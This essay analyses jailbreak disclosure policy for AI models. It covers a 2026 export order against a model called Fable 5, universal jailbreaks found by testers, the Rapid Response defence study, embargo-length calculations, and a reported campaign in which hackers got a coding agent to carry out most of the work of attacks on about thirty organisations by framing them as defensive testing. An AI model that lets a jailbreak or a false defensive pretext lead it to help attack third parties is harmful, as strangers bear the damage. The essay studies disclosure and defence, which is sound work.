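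OpenAI's next model is a good test of whether the government applied a consistent rule. Before GPT-5.6's general release on July 9, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, some of which worked throughout long autonomous tasks. The institute often needed only hours to develop them, according to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from Disclose.io. By CNAS's criteria of universality and depth, these jailbreaks were much worse than what Amazon had reported, but the Commerce Department did not impose an export order on GPT-5.6.

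The cases differed in important ways. The institute found its jailbreaks before the model's public release, and OpenAI says it had dealt with them by then, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* notes. The testers also had help that a criminal would not. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its rules, the reasoning of its monitoring system and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An outsider might have needed far longer than a few hours.

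In its own tests, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards in place, the best one it found let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI made further changes, the figure fell to zero. The repair stopped an attack OpenAI already knew about, but a new one might still succeed.

The government also restricted GPT-5.6, but it did so by asking OpenAI to limit the release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that from June 26 OpenAI limited the model to around 20 government-approved organisations. The White House cleared a wider release on July 8. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of control to become normal. Both companies' models were restricted for about two weeks, but Anthropic lost a product its customers were already using, while OpenAI's model had not yet reached the public.

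The order of events explains part of the difference in treatment. Delaying a launch is easier than recalling a model, and officials could reasonably prefer a company that let them examine its model first. But Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before launch. CNAS adds that Anthropic's launch documents had already disclosed a jailbreak by the UK institute, which took hours to develop for single exchanges and days to extend to autonomous tasks. Officials acted only after Amazon's report, even though the institute's finding sounds more extensive. Anthropic, however, maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

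OpenAI and Anthropic also set different limits. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6 let people use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, so a user could ask directly for much of what Amazon's researchers had to get from Fable 5 by working around its safeguards. A rule based on what the models would do for an attacker should have treated GPT-5.6 as at least as worrying as Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards were stricter, so there were more ways to get past them. If governments punish companies when someone bypasses their safeguards, without considering what the bypass gives an attacker, companies can protect themselves by forbidding less.

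The severity of the jailbreak clearly did not determine how officials responded, though the evidence does not prove that they singled out Anthropic for political reasons. They were improvising with a new kind of model, and by July they had some experience. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate. That gives companies a reason to involve the government early, which may be good, but they can't learn from it how secure their safeguards need to be.

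### The federal clearinghouse

The executive order of June 2 had set out a more orderly process before the crisis began. Developers could volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and agencies had until August 1 to produce a classified test for deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate how banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure scan for software flaws, confirm them and repair them.

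The clearinghouse mainly concerns flaws that AI finds in other software. Axios expected it to sort jailbreak reports too, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The Treasury's deadline passed in early July while the clearinghouse was still being set up. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which would benefit if the government valued its expertise, warned that the clearinghouse could become a committee that gathers information and then stalls on fixing the flaws.

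If the clearinghouse takes jailbreak reports, it could save a finder from having to contact five companies, and it could tell the Commerce Department how serious a report is before anyone drafts an order. But it would also put the report in front of agencies that can help ban the model. The NSA, which also breaks into foreign systems, might have its own uses for a working jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse in August, and the events of June are a good reason to keep the people who assess a jailbreak separate from those who can ban the model.

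### Publishing jailbreaks after the order

Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5's answers soon after the model launched in June, before the order. The hacker was known for same-day posts, but withheld the method for a universal jailbreak announced in July, citing the risk of model bans.

The announcement doesn't show whether the jailbreak was as powerful as Pliny claimed. Anthropic had disputed the June screenshots, and at the end of that month it said no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had been found. FAR.AI's tests in July put only a lower bound on the cost of finding one, so a gifted attacker may have found one. Someone who withholds a jailbreak method but wants to be believed could let an independent tester check it privately. Without such a check, customers learn only that someone says the safeguards are broken. The developer cannot repair them unless the finder reports the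 details.

Pliny's reasoning was also only partly sound. Posting a jailbreak in public might alarm officials too, but the June order followed a private report that an established company had brought to the White House, so keeping a jailbreak off X would not have prevented the order. The outcome depended on who took the finding to the government and how officials judged it.

One hacker's decision is weak evidence of a wider chilling effect, but anyone who relies on the models they test has the same incentive. Before June, the worst a researcher could expect from an honest report was usually a closed account or a lawsuit. Now a report might also lead to every other user losing access. Reporting privately to Anthropic does not remove that risk, because the company has promised to pass significant jailbreaks on to the government.

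The order led Anthropic to open its more permissive programme for hacking jailbreaks when Fable 5 came back. The same pressure could make other companies less open, since a developer that fears losing its product has more reason to dispute a report or keep it from outside experts.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical thresholds at which it becomes concerned about a model's abilities. A similar threshold for jailbreaks would help the people who find them as well as companies. Someone who had found a narrow jailbreak with no uplift could then report it without worrying that millions of people would lose access to the model. Officials who acted on the report anyway would have to explain why.

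## What carries over from ciphers and software to AI models

Since 1977, governments have restricted ciphers, exploits and an AI model, then dropped or loosened every one of those restrictions. Companies and researchers have added their own, and some are still in force. This history can help someone decide whether to publish a jailbreak, but only where an AI model resembles a cipher or an ordinary program.

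### Eight restrictions and who paid for them

| Case | What it covered | Who imposed it | Could anyone fix the flaw? | How it ended | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography research, 1977–1989 | Papers and inventions | The NSA, through secrecy orders and voluntary review | Only slowly, since cipher machines stayed in service for decades | The two disputed orders ended within months; voluntary review lapsed as the field grew | Researchers, inventors and designers of other ciphers |
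| Encryption software, 1991–2000 | Programs with strong encryption | The State Department, then the Commerce Department | There was no flaw; the programs protected their users | The government relaxed the rules under pressure from trade and lawsuits | Software companies, and web users still exposed to weak keys in 2015 |
| Lawsuits over exploits, 2001–2026 | Papers, talks and code | Companies and a transit authority, through the courts | Yes for Cisco's routers; no for most chips and discs already sold | Most orders failed or came too late; one delayed a paper for two years | Researchers, and owners who did not know their products were weak |
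| Intrusion software, 2013–2021 | Spyware tools and unpublished know-how about exploits | The Wassenaar members | Usually, if the finder could explain it to the software's maker | Members added exemptions in 2017, and the US followed | Researchers and companies working across borders |
| Software embargoes, 1988 onwards | Details of unfixed flaws | Finders and vendors, by agreement | Usually, within weeks or months | Most now end with a fix or a deadline | Users unaware of the risk, and overworked maintainers |
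| Research on attacking AI models, 2023 onwards | Code, prompts or harmful answers | The researchers themselves | Particular prompts, yes; the underlying weakness, often not | Some details came out after about 90 days; others remain secret | Defenders who have to rebuild the attack |
| Private bounties for weapons jailbreaks, 2025 onwards | Everything a participant finds | OpenAI and Anthropic, by contract | Often, though a variant may still work | Still in force | Finders, customers and other companies with the same weakness |
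| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The model itself | The Commerce Department | Yes, for the reported technique | The department withdrew the order after 18 days | Users worldwide, including people defending networks |

No final court ruling forced a government to give way in any of these cases, so someone who wants to publish a jailbreak today can cite an encouraging history but little binding precedent.

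Vague restrictions also deterred people from doing things that were legal. Bernstein waited three years to learn that he could publish his own paper, and Hewlett-Packard left a hacking contest because it could not tell how to get licences in time. An equally strict but precise rule would have done less damage. Officials also often withheld their evidence. In 1980 the NSA's lawyer asked a panel of academics to accept without proof that the danger was real. In June 2026, according to a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the government's letter gave no details of its security concern.

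Much of the harm fell on people the restriction was never meant to affect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how businesses in allied countries lost Fable 5 in the middle of their work, including those that reached it through other companies' cloud platforms. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to switch it off. Europe and China then built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Restricting a model can likewise push allies towards non-American suppliers. An embargo on one jailbreak does not give them that reason to switch.

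### Secrets that stayed secret

The public record probably makes secrecy look less effective than it was, because outsiders mostly hear about the secrets that got out. They know IBM hid differential cryptanalysis for about 16 years because one of its designers eventually said so. Inman's documented cases of harm from publication were classified, so outsiders could not check them. The flaws in one private collection of exploits stayed unknown to the public for almost seven years on average, and researchers could measure this only because the owners shared their records. If OpenAI fixed a dangerous jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement and nobody else found it, the public would not know about it.

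But the costs of secrecy are also hard to see. A student who drops a project after reading the export rules does not announce the decision, and a bank that trusts a weak safeguard may never learn that someone had reported the weakness. The known cases therefore understate both the costs and the benefits of secrecy by unknown amounts, so its unseen successes do not justify assuming that it works better than it appears to.

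The conditions under which a secret lasted are more informative than the number of secrets that got out. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer than Britain's discovery of public-key cryptography, probably because far fewer outsiders were looking for it. Thousands of people try to jailbreak popular chatbots, so a simple technique is unlikely to stay secret for long. An attack that only a handful of specialists could develop may stay secret longer.

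### A protective tool and an attack

The encryption controls of the 1990s restricted a tool that protects its users, whereas a jailbreak is a way to get past a protection. Zimmermann's program made email safer for people as soon as they used it, but the spread of a jailbreak makes the public safer only if someone uses the information to repair the model or to stop relying on it.

The campaigners' best argument in the 1990s was that controls on cryptography left ordinary people less secure. That argument supports access to Fable 5 much better than it supports posting a working jailbreak prompt, because security specialists were using Fable 5 to find and repair flaws when the government took it away. Attacks on ciphers and exploits for software are closer precedents for a jailbreak.

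Encryption controls probably delayed the use of encryption by people who would not go looking for it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore somewhat overstate the case when they draw the usual lesson that the controls failed because software is so easy to copy. That lesson also applies to only some of what governments might want to restrict in AI. People can copy a jailbreak or an open-weight model as easily as they copied Zimmermann's program, but they could not copy Fable 5.

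An order of this kind can therefore stop people from using one hosted model, but not from using AI to attack computers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers can turn to open-weight models or open ordinary accounts with other companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate it better at home.

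### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers, the best known of which is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it cannot replace all its cipher machines whenever the enemy captures one. Cryptographers still follow this rule, and they usually publish a new cipher so that others can try to break it before anyone depends on it. NXP ignored this rule when it relied on a secret cipher in its travel cards.

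Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers what to assume about their attackers. It doesn't address when someone who finds a flaw should announce it, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to publish every flaw. A company can follow the principle in private by showing trusted testers exactly how its safeguards work, as OpenAI did for the UK's AI Security Institute before releasing GPT-5.6.

The principle is also harder to apply to an AI model, because its safeguards have nothing like a key. If an enemy learns everything about a good cipher, changing the key makes it secure again. Retraining a classifier is the closest a developer can come to this, but the new version may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rapid Response* that attackers who know how a company updates its defences might design new attacks with that method in mind. Developers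 therefore have a reasonable case for keeping some details of their safeguards confidential.

Companies should not rely heavily on keeping their safeguards secret. The AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers worked from the outside, by sending a very large number of queries. Kerckhoffs's remedy of making security depend only on a secret key does not carry over to AI models, but companies should still heed his warning and plan for the day when attackers understand their safeguards.

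### Hosted models and open weights

A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. Software makers rarely have this advantage, as the slow and incomplete rollout of PHP's fix showed.

Repairing a hosted model also reveals less about the flaw. Outsiders could study Chainguard's early PHP patch, but they cannot read a new classifier on the developer's servers. People who already have the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working, but the repair reveals almost nothing to anyone else.

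A hosted model also needs little or no equivalent of Project Zero's 30-day wait after a fix, so a finder could publish soon after confirming that the fix works. Several companies could fix the same weakness on different days without exposing each other. The finder should still check every service that offers the model, since OpenAI's 2023 fix to ChatGPT apparently did not fully cover the copy on Microsoft's Azure.

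Developers cannot recall open weights once they have released them. Reporting an attack privately may help them improve the next version, but it does not protect anyone from the current one.

Open-weight models also affect how much harm a jailbreak of a hosted model can do, because they are among the tools an attacker could use instead. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

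| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model exploited to run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest models |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the models' scores roughly indicate what an attacker would gain from a complete jailbreak. In July, such a jailbreak would still have given considerable uplift. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32% overall on the browser test, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. If open models catch up, keeping a hacking jailbreak secret will give less and less protection, because attackers will not need it. The same may not be true of weapons jailbreaks, because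 open models may improve more at hacking than at biology.

### Several companies and outside victims

A flaw in one company's program usually stops being a threat once the company repairs it and users install the update, but a jailbreak that works on five companies' models remains a threat until all five have fixed it. A finder who waits for the slowest company lets it delay publication for as long as it likes, while one who publishes the method on schedule lets attackers use it on models that are still vulnerable. Chipmakers and their customers had a similar problem with Meltdown and Spectre, but they had a strong commercial interest in cooperating because the flaws put their own users' data at risk.

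The people harmed by a jailbreak often have no connection with the AI company. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by hackers it linked to the Chinese state. They had got its Claude coding agent to take part by presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Those organisations could not have protected themselves by updating Claude or cancelling a subscription.

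Two of the best arguments for publishing software flaws are weaker for AI models. A public warning lets the owner of a flawed router disconnect it, but someone targeted with a jailbroken model can do much less to protect themselves. Embarrassment may also put less pressure on an AI company, because customers can be happy with a chatbot even if it helps someone attack a stranger.

Google's bounty follows the same pattern. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists rewards for attacks that steal a model's parameters or alter a user's account, which hurt Google and its customers. It lists none for jailbreaks, which may hurt anyone. Jailbreaks therefore need a firm disclosure deadline more than most software flaws do, even though publishing a working jailbreak is more dangerous.

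### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to borrow their publication rules from software security. Any publication can help both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can patch it, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody should assume the same about AI research.

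OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it feared misuse. If someone used such a model to write convincing lies, no company could protect readers with a software patch. Defenders would have to change how people judge what they read, which is slow even when everyone knows about the problem.

One reply is that a jailbreak is more like a software flaw than like GPT-2, because it is a weakness in a product whose owner can change it. Davies, whose team at the AI Security Institute has worked with most of the leading companies, said the team had found attacks on GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers, then helped the companies fix some of them. This is good evidence that developers can use such reports. But the reports were private, so they do not show that publishing the attacks would also have helped.

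Another reply, which Zou and colleagues made in 2023, is that attackers will find the jailbreak anyway. This argument is convincing for a simple technique like theirs, but much less so for the institute's attack on the classifiers.

Shevlane and Dafoe's warning is strongest for working prompts and for a model's answers about weapons, because an attacker can use them immediately and nobody outside the AI company can make much defensive use of them. It is weaker for a general description of a weakness, which other developers can use to check their own models and which still leaves an attacker with most of the work to do.

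### Can a developer fix a jailbreak?

Google has argued that jailbreaks do not belong in a bug bounty because repairing them is a long-term job. In *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025), Kotsovinos and Flynn, two of the company's security executives, asked people to report harmful answers through the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons record the model version and the context of the answer, which Google's safety teams use to diagnose the behaviour and plan "long-term, model-wide safety training".

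Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Some of Peng's team worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, but the team released its test so that others could check it.

The researchers took six known jailbreak techniques and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, covering many harmful requests. Finally, the researchers trained a classifier on the imitations together with harmless questions, and attacked the protected models again.

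This defence cut the success rate more than 240-fold for techniques the classifier had seen and more than 15-fold for altered versions it had not seen. Adding the imitations lowered the average success rate across the original and altered versions from 12% to about 1.3%. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless questions than before.

The experiment used models from 2024. The team also prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would study the new defence and keep adjusting. Even a 15-fold reduction leaves some attacks that work, and someone with many accounts can keep trying. Peng and colleagues also note that others publicly broke some of the strongest earlier defences within hours of release.

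A fast repair also helps only if the company notices the jailbreak before it does serious harm. Peng and colleagues think their approach suits attacks that need a long series of exchanges, because the company has time to step in. It would be of little use if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

Google can act on a jailbreak report without a permanent fix for jailbreaks, which it rightly says nobody has. Blocking a class of attacks can take far less time than making a model robust in general, and a company can work on both at once. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5, for example, took about two weeks. An embargo should last long enough for the quick fix, because finders who had to wait for a permanent one might never publish.

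The same experiment also supports sending the developer a complete working example, which gives its engineers more to imitate than a thumbs-down on one bad answer would.

### How long an embargo should last

A simple calculation shows why the likelihood of rediscovery matters so much. Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak and agrees to an embargo of T days. Suppose also that other people are looking for it and that the rate at which one of them finds it, r, is the same every day. The chance that another party has the jailbreak by day t is then 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole embargo gives the expected number of days for which another party holds it:

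T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

| Rate of rediscovery per day | Chance of rediscovery within 90 days | Expected days in another party's hands, 90-day embargo | The same, 30-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.25% | 20% | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 59% | 30.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 99% | 70.2 | 14.5 |

The 0.25% row roughly matches the 2017 estimate for Android flaws. Nobody has measured the rate for jailbreaks, but it might be close to 5% for a simple trick that works on a popular chatbot, and far lower for an attack that takes a specialist team months to develop.

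Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 saves only three and a half days of exposure at 0.1% a day, which hardly justifies rushing a repair, but it saves almost 56 days at 5%. This reasoning is behind the shorter deadlines that Anthropic announced for software flaws in November 2026.

The formula's most serious omission is whether the fix arrives in time. Suppose the developer needs 60 days. With a rate of 5% and a 90-day embargo, another party would have a working jailbreak for an expected 41 days before the fix makes it useless. A 30-day embargo reduces that to 14.5 days, but the finder then publishes, and everyone can use the jailbreak for the 30 days until the fix. At a rate of 0.1%, the longer embargo is clearly better, because the shorter one only reduces another party's expected access from 1.8 days to 0.4 and still gives everyone the jailbreak for a month.

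A shorter deadline can still be the right choice if it makes the developer work faster, or if the finder publishes only a warning on day 30 and withholds the prompt until the repair is ready. If the developer fixes the jailbreak within a week, the rest of the embargo protects people from it only if a variant still works or other companies' models are still vulnerable.

The calculation also treats every rediscovery as equally bad, but the second finder might be a researcher who reports the jailbreak or a criminal who uses it every day. Some attackers may have had it before the embargo began. The rate of rediscovery is also unlikely to stay constant. It may jump when a better model can help with the search, or when someone carelessly hints at where to look, as happened with PHP.

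Finally, the formula assumes that someone reads the report on the first day. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Anthropic's new deadlines do not apply to AI-found flaws that no human has reviewed, which should spare maintainers some of this work. An AI company that opened its bounty to every jailbreak would need enough staff to sort the reports, because each day a serious one sits unread leaves one less day to fix the problem.
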